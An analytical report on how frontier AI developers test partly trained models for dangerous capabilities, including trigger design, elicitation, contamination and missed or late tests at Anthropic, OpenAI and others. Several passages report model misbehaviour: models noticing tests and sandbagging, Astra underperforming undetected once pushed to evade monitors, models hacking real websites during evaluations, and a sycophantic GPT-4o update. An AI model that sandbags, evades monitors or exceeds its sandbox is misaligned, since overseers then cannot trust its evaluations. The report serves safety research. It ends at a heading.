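Testers also cannot easily predict what RL will bring out of a checkpoint. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports repeated RL runs from checkpoints of small open models. All eight runs from an early checkpoint, at 5 billion tokens (pieces of text), ended with a score of zero. Of the eight runs from a checkpoint at 1,259 billion tokens, the best two reached 33 percent, but three reached no more than 17 percent, and at least one of those scored 3.5 percent or less. A developer that tried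 only one run could have concluded that the later checkpoint had no potential.

Inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a problem, also raises performance without changing the weights. Pimpale and colleagues left it out of their forecasts and warned that this might make the forecasts too low. A test result therefore applies only to roughly the amount of computation the testers allowed. If users later let the same model work ten times longer, they may find abilities the testers missed.

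The effect of safeguards may also change with scale. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared models with and without their safeguards in two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The difference in estimated dangerous capability was greater in larger models, so a developer that tested only the safeguarded versions would have underestimated how much dangerous capability increased with size. However, the estimate was indirect, because it multiplied how often a model answered dangerous questions by its score on harmless ones. Two families with fairly simple safeguards are also too few to establish a general pattern.

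### How predictable is the growth in ability?

A sixfold buffer is useful only if the developer can predict the effect of another sixfold increase. Anthropic wrote that, as of October 2024, capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, although it might need numerical predictions later. Research on ordinary benchmarks gives less reason for confidence in such predictions.

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores improved predictably as pretraining loss fell. They did so on 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction, or jumped suddenly in a way that would have been hard to foresee from smaller models. Results also depended on how the models were tested. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one study but an irregular one in another, which used fewer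 answer choices and differed in other ways.

These results come from existing studies of ordinary tasks, and better methods may make more of those tasks predictable. In one study, scores on BoolQ, a reading benchmark, seemed to have no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of loss, but a trend appeared over a wider range. A developer comparing two nearby checkpoints may likewise see no change in scores even though the ability is slowly growing.

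Abilities can also appear suddenly within a single run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (individual weights). For each size, they had ten complete runs with different random starting weights. They looked for when each model first got simple tasks right, such as continuing a repeated sequence.

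The point at which models learned the sequence task varied from run to run, and some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models tended to learn it earlier. In the runs the researchers examined closely, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. For most of training, those checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, less than 1 percent of the 143,000-step run. A 14-day test takes up 14 percent of the 100-day run in the example, so an ability that arrived this abruptly could appear while testers were still studying the previous checkpoint.

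A complex task such as planning a cyberattack requires many skills, unlike predicting one word in a repeated sequence. If a model learns these skills at different times, its overall performance may improve more smoothly than any one of them, or it may jump when the model learns the last skill it needs. The experiment shows that a smooth loss curve can hide sudden gains in ability, but it doesn't estimate how often dangerous abilities develop this way in frontier models.

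Forecasts across many models give a better idea of how large the errors are. Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on 38 models and six standard benchmarks, repeatedly fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. When they predicted the best models' scores directly from training compute, the typical error was about 12 percentage points. The most accurate method, with a typical error of about 8 points, used the release date to predict a general capability score and converted that into a benchmark score. These error figures are uncertain because there were few leading models to check against.

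The researchers then applied a similar date-based method to Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. They forecast that by January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 55 percent of the tasks with simple tools and 66 percent with stronger elicitation. They thought the difference was small partly because few people had tried hard to raise Cybench scores. A developer that used such a forecast to decide when to test would need one margin for the method's error and another for better elicitation.

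Even a dangerous ability that grows smoothly can escape a test. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model in which tests can only reveal a level of danger that the AI system has actually reached, and may miss it. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of detecting that a system has passed a given level is:

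1 − e^(−rd)

Here d is how far the system is past that level, and r is the sensitivity of the tests. When the system crosses the level, d is zero and so is the chance of detection, which rises only as the system moves further past it.

This explains why a warning level should sit well below the danger level. If d is measured in doublings of effective compute, a sixfold buffer is about 2.6 doublings. If r is 1, tests have about a 92 percent chance of giving a warning by the time the system reaches the danger level. If r is 0.5, the chance falls to about 73 percent. These values of r are invented for illustration, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real sensitivities are hard to estimate. Their model also places all dangers on a single scale. It still reveals a weakness that more frequent testing may not fix. If a developer has no good tests for some range of ability, a system can move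 through that range unnoticed. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests close to current abilities and tests for more severe dangers.

### Choosing a trigger

Compute triggers suit long stretches of pretraining, when the method stays mostly the same and the model grows quickly. They are weak once most of the improvement comes from RL, tools or inference-time compute. A shorter interval between tests helps with measurement errors during pretraining, but even testing at every doubling of compute would miss the RL stage in the example.

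A calendar trigger covers every kind of improvement, including those that nobody can measure in compute. The forecasting results lend it some support. The most accurate method started from the release date, probably because that date reflects better algorithms as well as larger runs. But the amount of progress in a fixed period can vary widely. In a 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic describes a hypothetical year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. At twice that rate, the increase would be 81-fold. A six-month interval would then allow ninefold growth instead of threefold, well beyond a sixfold buffer. A calendar trigger can be even worse within a single run, since the 100-day run in the example could start and finish between two six-monthly tests.

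Triggers based on stages of development catch changes in the kind of training. Obvious moments to test include the start of RL and the introduction of new data during pretraining. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* tested nine checkpoints across its five stages, including some partway through a stage, on SWE-bench Verified. The tests could distinguish the checkpoints, and the models ranked in the same order after light fine-tuning. Outsiders can also check more easily whether a stage has begun than whether effective compute has quadrupled. But one stage may last for most of the run. If the example's 16 units of pretraining form a single stage, a test at the end comes after the model has gone far beyond the buffer.

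A jump in screening scores is the most direct sign that the model has changed. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) starts with public benchmarks such as Cybench and has a deeper test in which the model attacks examples of secured targets in a safe environment. Anthropic's 2025 trigger also relied partly on automated tests. But someone has to decide when to run the screening tests, and a benchmark cannot reveal a jump in a skill it doesn't test. If an ability appears abruptly, the scores may give no warning until the model already has it.

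Each trigger misses something, so a developer would do best to combine them. It could run screening tests at short compute intervals, do a comprehensive assessment after a jump in scores or a change of stage, and set a calendar limit for improvements that the other triggers miss. The intervals should also shrink as the model approaches the danger level. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for this. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. If a test indicates that the model is only a threefold increase away from the danger level, a 4x rule would let it pass that level before the next test, even if testing took no time. A 2x rule would leave room for a further 1.5x increase during testing.

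## How is a partly trained model tested?

Testers usually have to modify a checkpoint before its scores mean much. The Frontier Model Forum has described in general terms how its members do this. More specific evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports developers publish when they release a model.

### From a saved copy to an expert-led test

The developer first decides which runs to test. A company with many research groups may exempt models trained with less than a set amount of compute from tests for dangerous capabilities. A small model with specialised training, such as on biological sequences, may still need these tests. For larger runs, researchers and testers look together for reasons to expect a big jump in ability, such as a better algorithm.

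To test a partly trained model, engineers save a checkpoint and copy it to machines that the training run does not need. Each copy creates another opportunity for theft. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists encrypted checkpoints and stricter isolation among the protections the company added during development. Most frontier developers also separate the testers from the team that builds the model, which makes the testers' judgement more objective.

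A checkpoint from pretraining does not reliably follow instructions, so testers can put a few solved examples in its prompt or briefly fine-tune it on instructions and answers. They can skip this step for a checkpoint taken well into reinforcement learning.

Next, the testers prepare the version without refusals, which the Forum calls a "low-refusal" model and Anthropic calls a "helpful-only" model. They may also train it in the dangerous skill.

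OpenAI used another method for some of the biology tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), counting each of the model's refusals as a correct answer. This gives a cautious upper bound, because the model would have got some of those questions wrong. But it can make a model look more capable merely because it refuses more often. Astra refused more than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributed the large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to safety training.

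The testers then connect the model to tools such as a command line and web search. They use a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results, so that the model can work through a long task. They also decide how many attempts the model gets, which can greatly affect its score. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts has about a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 (1 − 0.9^30). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a score of about 100 percent on the cybersecurity tasks in Cybench, counting a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. Such generous scoring suits threats where the attacker can keep trying and can see when an attack has worked.

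Testers may start screening with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores are close to a level of concern. The Forum recommends comparing the checkpoint with the older reference model at a similar stage of development, using the same prompting methods for both. Otherwise the checkpoint may look safer than a finished older model simply because its training is incomplete.

Even a careful comparison cannot show which of two models is better when their scores are close. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an update to the software for a virology test that includes images. With the old software, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new software, the same models scored 0.55 and 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. A gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between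 two checkpoints may not be meaningful either.

If the scores approach a threshold, testers examine the skills that experts think an attacker would lack without the model. In biology, one such skill may be solving problems in the laboratory. In cybersecurity, Google DeepMind's testing framework includes evading detection and hiding who carried out an attack. If a novice using the model still performs well below expert level, the testers may conclude that lack of skill would still hold an attacker back. They may be wrong if the experts chose the wrong skills, or if an attacker combines two models with different strengths.

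The most realistic tests simulate a large part of an attack. A model may have to find and exploit unknown flaws in test software without human guidance. The Forum suggests running the demanding laboratory trials with novices periodically, to measure the general level of risk, instead of for every model.

Experts also try to plan attacks with the model's help and then judge how useful it was. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, they rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. The biologists gave a median rating of 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. With so few experts, the choice of testers can change the result considerably.

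A harmless task can sometimes stand in for a dangerous one. Anthropic paired each of five PhD biologists with an expert in using language models and had the teams spend 16 hours devising a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Graders scored the two teams with a plant disease specialist slightly higher but could not reliably tell their work from the generalists' work. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise suggests that the model can make up for much missing expertise in planning, though it did not test whether anyone could carry out the plans.

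### Why the checkpoint differs from the finished model

A raw pretraining checkpoint can contain much of the relevant knowledge and still score badly. Suppose it gives the correct answer to 70 percent of the questions in a biology test, but the marking script can parse only half of those answers. It then scores 35 percent.

The effect is greater on long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 90 percent of the time and cannot recover from mistakes. It would complete the task in about 12 percent of attempts. At 98 percent per step, it would complete the task in about 67 percent. Later training could produce this improvement by teaching the model to use its tools properly, without adding any knowledge of weapons or computer networks. Because the tests that most resemble a real attack have many steps, a raw checkpoint can look most harmless on them.

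Testers can recover some of the missing information by giving partial credit or testing the component skills separately. The Forum reports that some developers are exploring such tests to find early signs of future abilities. In the example, a tester who scored each step separately would see a success rate of 90 percent instead of 12 percent, and have a better idea of how close the model was to completing the task.

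The scores of RL checkpoints are easier to interpret, but the developer will probably release different weights. Further training can improve one skill and weaken another, and safety training changes which questions the model will answer. The developer may also release the model with filters. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Testing the weights alone cannot show whether those safeguards work.

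Some versions do important work but are never released. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of how a team of agents running on an earlier version of Fable 5.2 rewrote a critical production service in another programming language. Testing the final weights would be a poor substitute for testing the version that had access to that service.

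### What developers report about their checkpoints

Anthropic tested "snapshots" of Claude Opus 4.6 from various points in training. It lists multiple snapshots with broad safety training, multiple helpful-only snapshots, and the final release candidate. Its account of the release process does not give the total number of snapshots or how far into training each one was. All three kinds come from after pretraining, so the list doesn't show whether Anthropic tested raw checkpoints.

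Anthropic checked a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance, according to a passage from the same card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The sample included transcripts from two partially trained snapshots, so at least two snapshots went through some of these tests before training ended.

Some of the snapshots did better in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others in tests of cyberattack or autonomous work. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in earlier Claude 4 models. It therefore considered every snapshot's scores, and many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

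Suppose one snapshot scores 60 in biology and 40 in cybersecurity, while another scores 50 and 55. Anthropic's method would give a combined profile of 60 and 55, although neither snapshot reached both. The method is cautious, and lucky scores tend to raise its estimates. But it covers a danger that testing only the release candidate would miss, because a thief could steal the snapshot best at cyberattack even if the developer never released it.

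For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again tested multiple snapshots, and the card gives more detail about which tests it ran on each. Refusals lowered the scores in expert red-teaming, trials with human participants and the automated tests for known biological weapons, so Anthropic took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It ran the automated tests related to novel weapons on the final snapshot. Elsewhere in the same chapter, however, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot. The more detailed account is more credible because it explains why Anthropic needed the earlier snapshot.

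Anthropic calls the earlier snapshot representative of the final model. However, even without its safety training, the model refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. It also gave overconfident plans and guessed at quantities, and Anthropic thinks these faults may be worse in the helpful-only version. Removing refusals may therefore reveal one ability while making the model worse in other ways.

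In its overview for Astra, OpenAI gives less information about testing during training. It describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a check on behaviour that must be complete before staff can start using the model. It does not mention any capability tests on checkpoints during the run.

### Weak elicitation

Different ways of running the same model can produce very different scores. In one automated test of AI research, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Anthropic also reran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The model scored 57.5 percent in one scaffold and 64.7 percent in OpenAI's own.

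More computation per problem often helps as well. Opus 4.6 scored 55.1 percent on Terminal-Bench at low effort and 65.4 percent at maximum effort. But on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, it scored 62.7 percent at high effort and 59.5 percent at maximum effort. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model will perform best at maximum effort.

The Forum advises testers to work closely with the people who do the later training, because they know how to get good results from the model. It also recommends leaving a margin for better elicitation techniques, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. For a checkpoint, the margin also has to cover the rest of training. Even Anthropic, which tests extensively, has admitted gaps in its own elicitation.

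### Tests that models have outgrown

A test stops being useful for tracking progress once models get nearly everything right. Opus 4.6 scored about 100 percent on Cybench, so a later checkpoint could be much better at cyberattacks without scoring higher. Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress, and it began putting more effort into harder tests and into monitoring for misuse.

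When a model outgrows a test, it also becomes harder to rule out that the model has crossed a capability threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on the virology test with images, on which human experts averaged 0.221. These scores don't prove that the model could help a novice make a weapon, but Anthropic can't cite low scores as evidence that it could not. Anthropic therefore treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold for known weapons and applies the corresponding safeguards.

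Human judgement can fill some of the gap left by automated tests. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the limits Anthropic had set on those tests for ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a staff survey. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could, with current or near-future tools, fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. The respondents knew the work well, but they were few and worked for the developer.

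Harder tests need to resemble the danger as well as produce a range of scores. Anthropic plans to retire a test in which models design DNA fragments to evade screening by DNA synthesis companies. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, but the marking can reject designs that might work and accept designs that would not. In another test, a simulated online influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored within the range for a harmful-manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models had apparently become too capable for the test and its targets were simulated.

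### Contamination

A model's training data may contain the answers to a test. Opus 4.6 scored 99.79 percent on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Anthropic suspected that such contamination had inflated the score. Anthropic tries to remove test material from the training data but acknowledges that its methods are imperfect.

Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, shows how contamination can work. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, publicly known flaw and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory could not explain the whole improvement.

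Contamination can look like sudden progress between checkpoints. If a benchmark's answers enter the training data between two tests, the later checkpoint may score higher without being more capable. New or private questions protect against this better than reusing a public benchmark. Testers also need to keep their private questions out of later training data.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may not behave as it would in real use. It may hide undesirable behaviour or deliberately score badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In simulations based on real coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. These figures exclude any cases in which the model suspected a test but did not say so.

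Testers cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal that it is deliberately underperforming. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected, though the experiment does not show that Astra does this of its own accord. Models do seem to be recognising tests more often. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor showed more signs of this than Astra did.

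The measurements can conflict. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found more openly expressed awareness in that model than in other recent ones, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, indicated the opposite. Anthropic was confident that the Petri result was wrong.

Developers have several partial remedies for models recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI suggests treating a test that a model has openly recognised much like a contaminated one. Anthropic reran some evaluations of Opus 4.6, including one on biological knowledge, while suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. This method does not require the model to state its suspicion, but its effectiveness depends on how well researchers can find the right representations.

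Anthropic also looks for suspicious reasoning in transcripts, such as its sample of 1,000. An addition to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarified that Anthropic still avoided training on the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning (Anthropic, 2025). Training against suspicious reasoning could teach a model to hide it. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever putting this into words. Mowshowitz doubts this will remain true and expects the check to fail when it matters most. His objection is strongest for the newest models, given what OpenAI found when it pushed Astra to evade detection.

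A related problem arises when a model helps to test itself. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results under time pressure. The company judged the risk insignificant, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals. That finding came from testing the same model, so it is less reassuring if the model could influence the tests. Using an older model for this work, or having people check every change, would reduce the problem but make testing slower.

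### What a pass or a fail justifies

A checkpoint passes if testers could not get it to show a dangerous level of ability with the methods and time they had. It fails if they could, or if it came too close to that level for them to rule it out. A model's success at a task is usually stronger evidence of ability than its failure is of inability, provided the testers have excluded contamination and shortcuts.

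| Result | Reasonable response | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Low score on a raw pretraining checkpoint | Continue pretraining with the existing security, and test again at the next trigger | How capable the model will be after fine-tuning and RL |
| Low score on an RL checkpoint after strong elicitation | Continue training with the existing safeguards until the next trigger | Whether later checkpoints are safe to use or release |
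| High score on a screening test | Start a comprehensive assessment and consider stronger security meanwhile | Whether the model could cause serious harm in practice |
| High score in a comprehensive assessment | Strengthen security and restrict access; stop training if the necessary safeguards are not ready | How often real attackers would succeed |

An unexpectedly low score can be a reason for more testing. The Forum warns that it may indicate a faulty test or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). If an RL checkpoint does much worse than an earlier one, testers should check for broken tools, refusals and sandbagging before concluding that the model has lost the ability.

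If a checkpoint fails a test for a dangerous ability, the developer has to keep protecting its weights until it has deleted every copy, even if the model it eventually releases passes the same test. A later checkpoint that scores lower may also regain the ability with further training.

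## Which promised tests came late or fell short?

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it also published a review of how well it had followed the old one. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) calls this the company's first such review and says it found "a small number of instances" in which Anthropic had not met every requirement. There were four such instances, and the best known, a round of tests that finished three days late, was probably the least dangerous.

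### Anthropic's four shortfalls

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests every three months, and the most recent round finished three days late. Testers had used the extra time to improve their elicitation, which the company said made the evaluations better. It also thought the policy had defined the interval ambiguously. The new version clarified the definition and extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. The three-month rule covered finished models as well as models in training, and Anthropic did not say which model it had tested late, so the delay may not have involved a model in training.

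The second shortfall concerned tests of autonomy, a model's ability to carry out long tasks unaided. The 2023 policy specified placeholder tasks meant to represent work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic switched to different tasks, which it believed measured the same standard better. It did not amend the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment. Anthropic removed the ambiguity and said it would clarify such points earlier. Replacing a weak test is good practice, but a developer that can replace tests without a public record could also drop one that its model is about to fail. Publishing the old and new scores side by side would remove that suspicion.

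Some of the tests also lacked two basic elicitation techniques. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a model attempts the same problem N times and a person or program picks the best attempt. If a model solves a problem in 20 percent of attempts, giving it eight attempts and a program that always recognises a correct solution raises its success rate to about 83 percent (1 − 0.8^8). If the program picks at random, the rate stays at 20 percent. The other technique was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Both are inexpensive and easy for an attacker to use. Anthropic had disclosed the gaps in its internal Capability Report and thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. It began tracking such gaps systematically.

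Finally, in one domain that it did not name, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer. Its techniques could not confidently predict a model's capabilities after a sixfold increase in effective compute, so the company relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. It responded by acknowledging the problem in the new policy. The announcement gives the other three shortfalls as examples, but this one appears only on a supplementary page.

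### An honest correction or a looser rule?

Anthropic's account of the delay is reasonable. A fixed deadline rewards testers for finishing on time, even if a few more days would reveal more of what the model can do. Better elicitation generally raises scores, so the extra work made it harder for the model to pass. The delay added little risk. Even if effective compute had been growing fourfold every three months, three more days would have added only about 5 percent. Anthropic also volunteered the information, which outsiders would otherwise have been unlikely to discover.

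The remedy is harder to defend, because Anthropic had overrun by three days and extended the testing interval by about ninety. A two-week grace period would have taken the pressure off the testers and kept the three-month rule. At the same hypothetical growth rate, a model's effective compute would grow 16-fold over six months. Version 2.0 kept a separate criterion for fourfold growth, which limited the damage, but the calendar rule existed to catch improvements that don't show up in training compute.

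Anthropic changed or clarified the policy in response to three of the four shortfalls. Only one remedy, tracking elicitation gaps, directly changed how it tested models. The company concluded from the review that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. More flexible policies make future breaches less likely because they require less of the company.

Anthropic dropped one promise from its policy before it came due. In 2023 it said it would define ASL-4, the next level of its safety scale, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, this meant specifying both the capability thresholds and the "warning sign evaluations" before training an ASL-3 model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, its policy contained ASL-4 thresholds but not the detailed evaluations.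 A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but did not highlight it in the main version history.

Anthropic did not break its policy as it stood in May 2025. But it had earlier promised to design the next tests before they were needed, which is valuable when capabilities grow quickly. Obsolete also reports the company's defence that it cannot change the policy at will, because the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process makes a careless change less likely, but it doesn't prevent the company from dropping a requirement that has become inconvenient.

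Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about a later report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise, he argues, they would never dare to make strict ones. He wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when an event is about to trigger it, and thinks companies should put up with some real drawbacks of a rule that now seems foolish. By that standard, Anthropic was right to take the three days and disclose them, but its reasons did not justify doubling the interval.

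### Which shortfall mattered most?

Anthropic judged the risk minimal in all four cases, arguing in part that its evaluations still showed its models to be "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. Two of the shortfalls weakened that evidence. Weak elicitation makes a model look further from a threshold than it is, and without a demonstrated buffer, nobody knows how much more training would take the model past it.

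The missing buffer was the most serious shortfall, at least for testing during training, because without a buffer a result applies only to the checkpoint tested. Anthropic could fix the elicitation gaps by rerunning the tests with best-of-N sampling and chain-of-thought prompting, provided it still had the checkpoint. It had no comparable way to add the buffer, because the necessary forecasting techniques did not exist.

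The best counterargument is that tests do not need to be precise when a model is far from a threshold. Anthropic's models may well have been that far away in October 2024, but a developer cannot rely on that distance for long. Seven months later, little more than one of the new six-month intervals, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. Opus 4 was a new model, so this does not prove that the 2024 tests were wrong.

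The elicitation gaps are the next most serious problem, because they could bias every result toward false reassurance. The change of autonomy tasks would have mattered a lot if the old tasks had given a worse result, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they did. The delay was the least serious of these problems.

### What Anthropic has reported since

Five months before the review, Anthropic had set up a way for staff to anonymously raise concerns about breaches of the policy with the Responsible Scaling Officer. The announcement was copied to the forum LessWrong as *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*. One reader there proposed that Anthropic show the reporting rules to an outside auditor, who would publish a verdict on them. Another asked about reporting to governments.

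The choice of recipient was a weakness because an employee who thought the company was skipping a test would have reported it to one of the executives leading the development of the models. The officer at the time was Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded the reporting channels and gave employees an informal way to ask whether something might be a violation. It published the revised rules in March. By July 2026, Anthropic listed an emergency system, a general forum for safety concerns and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the policy. On the same page, Anthropic still says that it runs evaluations "at defined intervals", although its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer sets an interval for testing a model in training.

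Anthropic now discloses failures mainly through its periodic Risk Reports. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, left the discussion of past decisions and progress on safeguards to later editions. The August edition has a section on "safety process failures", which Mowshowitz discusses at length. Most of the failures he describes concern training and monitoring, but some affect how far anyone can trust Anthropic's tests.

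The most important case involved the model's chain of thought, which Anthropic tries not to train on. The company found that this reasoning had nevertheless leaked into reward calculations during reinforcement learning. The leak affected an estimated 0.2 percent of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.7 percent for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 5.1 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

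The company thinks the leak substantially reduced its ability to monitor Mythos Preview by reading the model's reasoning, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. A clean transcript from Mythos Preview is therefore weaker evidence against deliberate underperformance than one from a model without the leak, even if the testers finished all their work on time.

Another mistake shows that Anthropic does measure some models partway through training. A faulty dataset taught an early stage of the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to engage in bad behaviour as well as report it. Anthropic tested how easily that early model would continue a harmful answer someone else had started, and it did so about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a comparable point in training. Anthropic fixed the dataset and restarted training from before the error. Because the test measured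 the model's behaviour, it is weak evidence of how regularly Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities mid-run.

Tests can also fall short because the testing environment is faulty. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and that three incidents involved hacking real websites. The testers thought the runs were contained, and Anthropic discovered the problem only through a large retrospective review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

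An up-to-date test may also give the developer very little information. The August report covers Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally and describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident" in its assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer showed improvement. The remaining measures showed gains of different sizes. On a general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

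Outsiders have accused Anthropic of one further lapse in 2026. Version 3.0 of its policy required it to publish a risk discussion when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. It also had to publish one within 30 days of deploying a model internally if it determined that the model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and published its risk discussion 42 days later, on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a LessWrong post, argues that the company probably broke the first requirement because its launch partners had received the model weeks before the announcement.

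A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that ordinary people can use the model, and they could not. The author finds the 30-day requirement even harder to judge. Anthropic had described one of the risks from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it is unclear whether that counts as significant. The policy also set no date by which Anthropic had to decide, so a company could postpone the 30-day deadline by postponing the decision that triggers it.

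The accusation concerns a late document, and even if it is right, Anthropic may have run all the tests on time. The author thinks the policy's details matter fairly little for the largest risks, but worries about a company that cannot reliably follow its own checklist. Deciding whether a release is public should be much easier than deciding whether a partly trained model is dangerous.

### Rushed tests at other developers

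According to Obsolete, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's safety testing before release had shrunk from months to days, which is the best-known report about the company. Around the same time, an OpenAI employee boasted that an update to GPT-4o was the quickest the company had shipped to its main line. Within days, OpenAI withdrew updates to the model because it had become so agreeable that it affirmed almost anything users told it.

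A rushed test before release exposes users to a model that the developer does not understand well enough, while a missed test during training can leave weights under inadequate security for weeks, even if the developer later tests the finished model thoroughly. A short final round of testing may be reasonable if testers have already examined several checkpoints close to the finished model. It is much more worrying if no one has seriously tested the model before.

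It is unclear from the press report which of these applied to OpenAI. Until April 2025, the company's policy promised a test at every doubling of effective compute. The final tests took days, but we can't tell from that whether OpenAI had run the earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a few days are enough for automated comparisons, but they leave little time for a laboratory trial with novices or for investigating an unexpected result.

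Google DeepMind drew criticism for releasing its flagship model in 2025 several weeks before publishing a safety report. Obsolete describes the first version of the report, published in April, as light on details. The company may have finished its tests before the release, but until it published the results, outsiders could not check which tests it had run or on which version of the model.

The version tested matters because a developer may release different weights from the ones it tested. This can be acceptable, and Anthropic gave a good reason for doing it with Mythos 5.1. A developer falls short if it presents an earlier version's scores as the released model's, or if it has no evidence that later training changed the model little.

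It is harder to tell whether Meta or xAI has missed an interim test, because neither promised one at a fixed date or amount of compute. According to Mowshowitz, Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. If that is accurate, it is unclear who at xAI would be responsible for noticing a missed test.

### Why silence is weak evidence of compliance

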